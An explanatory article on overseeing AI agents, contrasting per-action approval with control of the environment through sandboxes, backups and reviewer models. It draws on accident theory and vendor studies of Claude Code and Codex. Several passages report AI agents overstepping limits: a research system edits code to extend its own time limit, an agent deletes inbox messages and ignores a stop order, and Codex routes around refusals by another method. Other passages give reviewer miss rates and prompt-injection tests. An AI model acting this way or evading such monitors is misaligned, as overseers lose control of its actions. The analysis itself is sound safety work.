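# Overseeing the environment an AI acts in versus approving its individual actions

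## Two places to put oversight of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools to do things like run code, change files or send messages. Overseeing an agent means supervising it closely enough that people can recognise its failures and deal with them. People can oversee its individual actions, by allowing or refusing each one before it runs, or its environment, by controlling conditions such as which files it can reach, how mistakes can be undone and who is on hand to notice them.

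Companies that sell agents have tended to advertise that users can approve the agent's actions. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent mode in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control because the system would ask permission before doing anything of consequence. Passi and Singh (2026) quote and reject that assurance in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a pause button is little help to a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Builders and employers have to create the conditions that would let a person know these things.

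### How a goal becomes a series of actions

A user states a goal in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan of steps. Software around the model carries out a step by calling a tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step or changes the plan. Each tool call is one action, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message. The loop runs until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it.

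Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The model may misread the goal, or it may read the goal correctly, make a sensible plan, and then lose track of a piece of information halfway through. People let older tools perform a task, but they also give agents discretion over how to do it.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that supplies the model with tools, memory, credentials and approval gates), E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Permissions and means of recovery lie outside the model, so a model's authority to act need not match its capability. Performance also depends partly on the model's surroundings.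 Zhu and Cai cite work on coding agents in which changing the available commands and feedback altered the results without a change of model.

For oversight, it makes sense to take H and E together. An agent's environment is then everything around it that shapes what its actions can do: access, data, tools, ways to undo actions, workflow, staffing and other agents.

### One folder and two overseers

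Suppose an office manager tells an agent to tidy a shared folder. The agent plans to list the files, sort them into subfolders by year and delete the duplicates.

Under per-action approval, a person or a program allows or refuses each action before it runs. Suppose an agent asks, in separate requests, to create a subfolder named 2024, move a budget file into it, and delete a second budget file with "copy" in its name. A careful approver opens both budget files, finds a figure in the copy that the original lacks, and refuses the deletion. The strength of this method is that the approver can apply knowledge of the particular case at the last moment when refusing causes almost no disruption. By the two-hundredth request, however, the approver may no longer open both files, a decline in attention called approval fatigue.

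Environment oversight means setting, watching and correcting the conditions an agent works in instead of ruling on each action. Before the agent starts, the person who runs the office's file system gives it access to this folder but not to the payroll folder next door. Deleted files stay in a recycle bin for thirty days, and a backup runs every night. The agent gets no email tool, and the job starts on a weekday morning, when the people who know the files are at work. The person can make all these decisions without judging what should happen to the budget file. If the agent wrongly deletes it and someone notices within thirty days, they can restore it. But if the agent had an email tool and sent a confidential file to the wrong address, the recycle bin couldn't bring it back.

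The two levels differ in what a person judges and when. An access right also blocks individual actions, but the administrator who set it judged a whole class of actions once, in advance, by ruling out changes to payroll. The approver judges a single deletion when the agent proposes it.

A limit also has to be one the agent cannot change. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI. Its developers had set time limits on experiments and wanted the system to speed up any that ran over. When one did, the system instead tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

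Approving a whole plan lies between the two levels. The office manager reads the intended steps before work begins and can remove or add some. A reader who knows the job can also notice missing steps, such as copying the folder first, which no single approval request would show. But agents revise their plans when they meet errors or unexpected files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, report that experienced developers who supervise coding agents treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A manager who has approved "delete the duplicates" has not yet seen which files the agent counts as duplicates.

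People can also read the record afterwards, but this takes longer than it sounds. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. Logs are useful only if an employer gives someone time to read them, so staffing is as much a part of the environment as access rights are.

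### Four ideas from the study of accidents

Decades before language models existed, psychologists and engineers were studying how people supervise machines and how accidents happen in organisations. Four of their ideas bear directly on where to put oversight.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines control rooms in process plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand get worse at it and remember less about how the plant behaves. They also lack a feel for its current state, which manual operators acquired by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge calls checking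 a computer's decisions in real time "an impossible task" for the operator if the computer was installed because it decides better than a person.

The half-hour figure is a poor guide for agents, because a request for approval halts the work and draws the approver's attention, which a steady dial never did. The loss of skill and context carries over better. An approver who has not handled the files for a year does not know which budget is the live one. Mitchell and colleagues make this case for agents at length, but in a position paper that takes much of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with chatbots. For machines that catch operators' mistakes, Bainbridge preferred checking the effects of actions to checking their sequence, except where the order itself matters, because a check on effects assumes nothing about the strategy. For the folder, such a check could simply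 compare the list of documents before and after.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as hastily approving a deletion. Others are latent conditions, such as a backup that has stopped running. The review *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* gives poor management decisions and flawed technological design as further examples of latent conditions. Approving an agent's individual actions is therefore one defence among several, and a weak one if the approver takes less care because there is supposed to be a backup.

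In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) asked why defences weaken. People have some freedom in how they do a job and use it to save effort, while managers press for lower costs. As a result, everyday practice drifts towards the edge of what is safe. Where there are several defences, a breach of one has no visible effect, so nobody finds out how close the edge is. Rasmussen used the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had impaired the ship's stability. Managers had transferred it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each party was economising within its own department, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented the final error, another would very likely have triggered the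 accident later.

The folder example illustrates the point about several defences. Quick approval of a deletion does no harm as long as last night's copy exists. If someone has switched off the backup to save storage, the same quick approval is dangerous, but the approver's screen looks the same. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it. Here, the system could show the date of the last successful backup beside every deletion request.

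Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object to explaining accidents as chains of failures, and they count the Swiss cheese model as one such chain. Accidents also happen when every part works as specified. As the Mars Polar Lander came down, its legs unfolded and the sensors on them falsely signalled a touchdown. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not cover it, and the program shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose theory the handbook applies, therefore treats safety as a matter of control. People and devices at every level have to enforce constraints on the behaviour of the whole system, and they need feedback on whether the constraints hold. The handbook gives the example of air traffic control. If every airline picked its own best time to land at Heathrow, there would be chaos, so a controller above the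 airlines has to keep the aircraft apart.

Leveson's disagreement with Reason is narrower than it appears in the handbook, because Reason's latent conditions already include bad design. Leveson adds a different starting point, which is to state a constraint, such as that nobody may delete the only copy of a document, and then ask who or what enforces it. An approver could enforce it, and so could access rights or a backup.

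### Four ways an action can be unsafe

Leveson's theory comes with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and examine every control action, meaning every command a person or device can give. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The same four apply to the agent in the folder.

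| How the action is unsafe | Automatic brakes | Agent tidying the folder | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | The agent never copies the folder before rearranging it | Nothing |
| Given when harmful | Braking during take-off | The agent deletes the only signed contract, taking it for a duplicate | A request to delete one file |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too long after touchdown | The agent deletes the duplicates and makes the safety copy afterwards | Two requests, each reasonable alone |
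| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Brakes released before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The agent locks the folder while it works and leaves it locked | A request to lock the folder, and none to unlock it |

Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts state the context along with the action. Braking is a normal action for an aircraft, for example, but it is dangerous during take-off. Similarly, deleting a file is harmless if another copy exists and disastrous if none does. When an approval request shows only the command, the approver has to find out whether there is another copy.

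They also state that the four categories are provably complete. The last category applies only to actions that have a duration. If braking consists of two separate commands, start and stop, then a failure to stop in time is a stop command that came late or never came. Most of what an agent does consists of separate commands, so the locked folder is a missing unlock command and belongs in the same category as the missing safety copy.

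Per-action approval can overlook these missing commands because an approver rules only on what the agent proposes, and an omission, a harmful failure to act, produces no proposal. Even an approver who never tires and answers every request correctly would not be asked about the folder's missing safety copy. Someone who knows the work may remember the copy unprompted, but that depends on their own understanding of the job, which Bainbridge gives reasons to expect will fade. Hospitals face the same problem. A patient can get worse without anyone taking a wrong action that could be vetoed, so nurses keep collecting and interpreting information about their patients, which the profession calls nursing surveillance.

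The administrator can address the omission through the environment, either by scheduling a backup that does not depend on the agent or by requiring that a copy exist before any deletion runs. A program can then enforce that requirement by checking for the copy and refusing the deletion if it is missing.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems, the missing context and the missing action, with an agent that manages a calendar using tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user books a clinic appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent proposes moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. The user approved moving the meeting, but the damage came from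 the wording of the email.

The researchers use STPA to derive two requirements from this. Notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and every change to an event must be followed by a message to each attendee. The second requirement guards against an omission. The researchers propose enforcing such requirements with four kinds of rule, applied by software that the agent cannot bypass. The software always blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows others without asking, and asks the user only about uncertain or high-stakes cases. Users still approve individual actions in this design, but only a small share of them.

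The results so far are preliminary. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the scheme and used a program to search sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. They had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's actions. The scheme also depends on accurate labels, since a rule against sending private data doesn't protect an appointment title that nobody has marked as private.

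Other researchers have applied the same kind of checklist to systems built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a six-item version and reports that language models are good at working through it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis. The hazards it lists include a model call that leaves no log entry (an omission) and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors (a problem of order).

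### Five kinds of failure

Each of the four ways describes a single command. Rasmussen's ferry and Leveson's airports show that harm can also build up across many commands, actors and months. Adding this cumulative harm to the four gives five kinds of failure against which to test each level of oversight.

The simplest case is a local violation, a single proposed action that anyone can recognize as a breach. For example, an agent might ask to delete the payroll folder. An alert approver would refuse, and limits on the agent's access rights would also prevent the deletion.

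An approver can spot a cumulative violation only by relating an action to earlier steps. For example, an agent gathers staff addresses into a temporary file to compare two lists. An hour later, it moves its temporary files into a subfolder that clients can open. The approver reviewing the move sees an uninformative filename and would have to remember what went into the file to notice the breach.

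An omission leaves even less to look at. The agent never makes the safety copy, or never tells colleagues where their documents have gone.

Emergent harm is a form of distributed harm, which consists of many contributions that are each small or acceptable by themselves. It arises from the way two or more actors respond to one another, and none of them needs to intend it. Suppose two departments each set an agent to organize the same folder, one by year and the other by client. Each agent keeps re-sorting the files the other has moved. Every move looks sensible to the person approving it, but together the moves leave nobody able to find a document.

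The conditions an agent works under can drift slowly without any action by the agent. Someone widens its access because the requests have become a nuisance. Someone else cuts the recycle bin's retention period from thirty days to seven to save on storage, and the colleague who knew the files takes another job. Per-action approval does not catch these changes. Environment oversight could, but the people who make them are often the ones who are supposed to be watching the environment.

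## Coding agents that ask permission for each action

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before most actions that could change something. Anthropic then switched the default to a reviewer model, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment on more than a thousand people and figures on how users had answered permission prompts.

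### What a prompt asks

Users can still choose the older arrangement, which Anthropic calls Manual mode. In this mode, the agent can read the project's files and run a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. It must ask the user before it edits a file or runs almost any other command. One prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command `npm test` with the description "Run the test suite". The user can approve this command once, approve it along with later commands that begin the same way, approve it and hand the session over to the reviewer model, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent stops working unless the user gives a reason, in which case it receives the reason and continues.

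The program around the model enforces the permission prompt, so the model cannot skip it. Asking the model to be careful is a weaker safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and ignored an order to stop.

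However, Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can, and the command's text may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically.

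### The case for asking

The best argument for asking the user is that the user knows what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent looked for jobs with similar names, picked the closest match and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague. The user could have seen at a glance whether it was the right job, while anyone else would have had to investigate.

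Anthropic's engineers ran into the same difficulty when they tested the reviewer model. In most of the misses they examined, the model had identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to shared code), it isn't clear whether the agent may overwrite the code's history on the server. A permission prompt is a way to ask the user, who is the only one who can settle this.

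A prompt also gives a person a last chance to prevent harm from an irreversible action, but this matters for few actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by the company's business customers and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For the rest, someone can correct a mistake afterwards if they notice it. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to require approval for a small class of actions, but it doesn't justify a prompt for each of the others.

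Finally, when an agent asks permission for each action, a person has authorised what it does. Mitchell and colleagues trace today's "human in the loop" partly to debates about autonomous weapons, in which a person has to authorise consequential actions. Approving a deletion means accepting it in a way that merely starting the agent does not. But that acceptance means little if the person did not understand the request.

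Anthropic accepts much of this but disagrees about how many users are careful. Its engineers wrote that a user who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with the reviewer model, and in its August announcement the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the reviewer model.

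The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer model blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the model allowed. These counts are enough to work out the remaining combinations:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
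| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom half of the table suggests that a person will catch little of what a program misses. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only about 5% of those it let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the model alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. Bainbridge's operators lost concentration watching a source where little happened, but here attention seems to have fallen even though every prompt halted the work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from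 the start.

The early 17% rate matters at least as much as the later fall. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure. More breaks might have brought the later rate back up to 17%, which was already poor.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to working developers. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the test and published it to support a decision about that product. The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the project. They also didn't know what the project was for, and the case for asking permission depends on users knowing that. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the test measured how well people notice a rare event without warning. Someone who had just caught one might well read the next prompt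 more closely.

The announcement also doesn't include the number of harmless commands that either side refused in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Blocking too much is unlikely to explain the model's score, because an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate test on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff.

The test was easy in one respect, because the violation in the planted command was visible in the request itself. An approver who misses most violations of this kind is unlikely to do better with one that depends on something the agent did an hour earlier.

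There is also some evidence from people working on their own code. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the reviewer model. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

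### When people do refuse

People are sometimes less permissive. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or rejected every action blocked 59.6% of these.

This result is much better than 13.6%, and the set-up may explain why. More than a third of the requests were improper, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. There were only 18 requests, and each described its effect in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The improper actions were also mild. Of these participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Those who approved the phone call may have thought it was a good idea.

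Two other groups tested ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven improper ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the improper actions, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Participants in the other group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. They blocked only about 40% of the improper actions, and most of the rest went ahead because a participant approved them when asked.

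Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, which makes that comparison somewhat less reliable. Still, it suggests that a settings page doesn't automatically lead to environment oversight, since a rule set to "ask" still requires a person to approve each action it covers.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which is plausible, but the rate alone can't prove it. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect approver who refuses only dangerous requests approves 99.9% of them, and a person who never looks approves 100%. That difference is too small to tell them apart, and the actual 3% of refusals may include many that had nothing to do with danger. The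 reviewer model lets through more than 99% of harmless actions. Finding out whether someone is paying attention requires planting a bad request and seeing whether they refuse it, as the experiment did. Hospitals that require two people to check each dose of medicine have a similar problem, because nearly every dose is correct.

Many users avoid at least some of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

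Claude Code can research a task and present a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve individual actions. This gap makes reviewing plans look slightly more effective as a check than it is. The refusal button for a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many of the rejections are probably from people who wanted the work done another way.

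Even so, the amount the user approves at once seems to matter. The user reviews a plan once, while the goal is fresh in their mind, and the plan is written in terms of that goal. A developer who wanted a small repair can see from the plan that the agent proposes to rewrite half the program. A single command such as `npm test` gives them almost nothing to disagree with. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative form. Previews of changes and abstract plans are more informative, but products mostly use them for file edits and whole plans.

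Approving plans also has a drawback, because a plan leaves out details, as the office manager's "delete the duplicates" did. Anthropic's experiment did not include plans with dangerous steps planted in them, so we don't know whether people would notice such steps. Approving a whole plan instead of each action probably makes it easier to catch a misunderstanding of the task but harder to catch one bad deletion.

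### Approving less and interrupting more

As users gain experience, they approve individual actions less often and interrupt the agent more. In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

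Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt later. Experienced users let the agent work, watch, and step in when something looks wrong. The researchers caution that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approval. They also note that software is unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not carry over to law or medicine.

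People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). So people were mostly steering the work. An interruption also comes after an action has begun, which is too late to stop an email from being sent, although bad code can still be fixed.

Anthropic concludes from this evidence that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic has an obvious interest in fewer interruptions to its product, but the experiment supports its criticism of approval rules fairly well, since a legal requirement to approve each action would not have helped those 910 testers.

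The second half is less certain, because watching also takes attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other safeguards. These developers also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent did ask. Some of them may still have been watching closely, since 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of its actions.

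The same survey suggests that careful developers have this problem too. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much people used agents. These figures are self-reported, but respondents had little reason to make themselves look worse.

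### Designing for the person who approves

Mitchell and colleagues would agree with Anthropic that clicking through prompts is poor oversight. They blame the design of agents and the workplaces that use them. Users have to do their own jobs and check the agent's actions for safety at the same time, while technical details arrive faster than anyone can read them. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow, critical thinking when an unusual request appears. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who use agents for a long time lose the skills they need to judge such requests.

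They also fear that the damage could affect the agents themselves. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's hurried approval counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and approvers would look even less closely. They present this as a prediction. It would only require developers to treat approval as proof of good work, even if nobody wanted inattentive users.

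Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include both kinds of oversight. Software could ask for a decision only where human judgement is needed and present related changes together, so that the user reviews a complete piece of work. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training. This would involve monitoring staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers may reuse the results to judge performance.

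Breaks address the decline over a long session, but not the testers' poor results at the start. Presenting changes together looks more promising. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the line-by-line differences in the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may simply check both the code and the actions. Other researchers are working on the permission prompt itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, reports a study in which 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests through four interfaces.

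One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. Still, users are interrupting agents at a rising rate, which is some evidence that they are adapting. It shows that people are finding a style of supervision that suits them, but it doesn't show that this style catches the dangerous cases.

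Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

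About three quarters of respondents still looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Nearly all were more willing to allow actions that only read information, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. They were relying on the environment to decide how much attention an action deserved, which is sensible as long as the environment is as safe as they think it is.

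Salerno and colleagues draw two lessons for the design of permission prompts. First, a tool should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. Some proposed systems learn from past decisions to make future ones, and they could turn careless approvals into a standing policy. Second, a tool should let the user refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but each refusal applied to only one command, so the agent was free to look for another. Codex then stopped asking and continued the work a different way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was respecting the limits they had tried to set.

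When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time.

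## Coding agents checked by a second model at the edge of a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can act without reaching anything outside. For a coding agent, this is usually the project folder. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can change files only in that folder and have no network access by default. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the operating system enforces these limits on each command and every program it starts, so a script such as `setup.py` can't write to another folder, whatever it contains.

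Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are for actions the sandbox blocks but the work often requires, such as downloading a package or sending code to a shared server. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began passing these decisions to a reviewer model.

### Ten thousand actions in Codex

By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run commands there without network access. It has to ask permission to do anything else. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the same sandbox but has a second Codex agent answer these requests instead of the user. The second agent considers what the user asked for, the surroundings, a written security policy and the likely effect of the action.

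Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused; the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused; the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

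With Auto-review, the user faced three prompts instead of the 720 they would have faced with manual approval. Most of this reduction came from the sandbox, which made review unnecessary for 93% of the actions.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. A model's 99% approval rate is no better evidence of care than a person's 97%. OpenAI therefore tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached while trying to help, for example by weakening a security setting. It also refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from three kinds of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads in order to divert it from its user's task. The refusal rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2% when the test included deletions and tampering with data, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer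 that the cases it let through were not serious.

One reason to use a separate reviewer, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that it has no task to complete. Training pushes the main agent to complete its task, so it may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The instruction addresses the problem of the developer whose refusals each covered only one command, but the model may not follow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes a firmer safeguard, a program that interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

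### Auto mode step by step

Anthropic's version, auto mode, had become the starting mode for Claude Code on every plan by November 2026. It handles each action in a fixed order:

1. A program checks the user's own rules. A rule can block an action, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
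2. Actions that only read information generally run freely, and so do edits to files in the project folder, apart from a list of protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers keep a history of their project's files and can inspect and reverse an edit later.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides.
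4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The last step needs a user, so Claude Code originally ended an unattended run when the number of blocked actions reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action.

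Auto mode and the sandbox are separate features, and a developer can use either or both, so commands are less reliably confined than in Codex. A Codex command without permission to leave the sandbox cannot leave it, even if the command does something unexpected. In auto mode without the sandbox, a command that the reviewer wrongly approves can reach anything the user's account can.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because the agent could argue the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results of tool calls because those may contain planted instructions. When its engineers put both back, the reviewer did worse at spotting overreach. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it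 blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

With this design, if an agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up for itself.

Agents can also hand part of a task to other agents. The main agent's instructions look like a user's to a helper agent, so anything the helper does in response seems authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, while it is still clear that the user did not write it. When the helper finishes, the reviewer checks its work and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

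### How often the reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, about twenty times as many. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to avoid most of those false alarms.

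The 17% miss rate represents nine misses out of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic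 had seen. The 7% can't be compared directly with the earlier 17% because the cases were different. An attack that sends secrets to a stranger has no innocent explanation, whereas an agent that overreaches is usually doing something close to what the user wanted.

Vague requests are much harder to review. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. An answer key listed what each agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what was allowed, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

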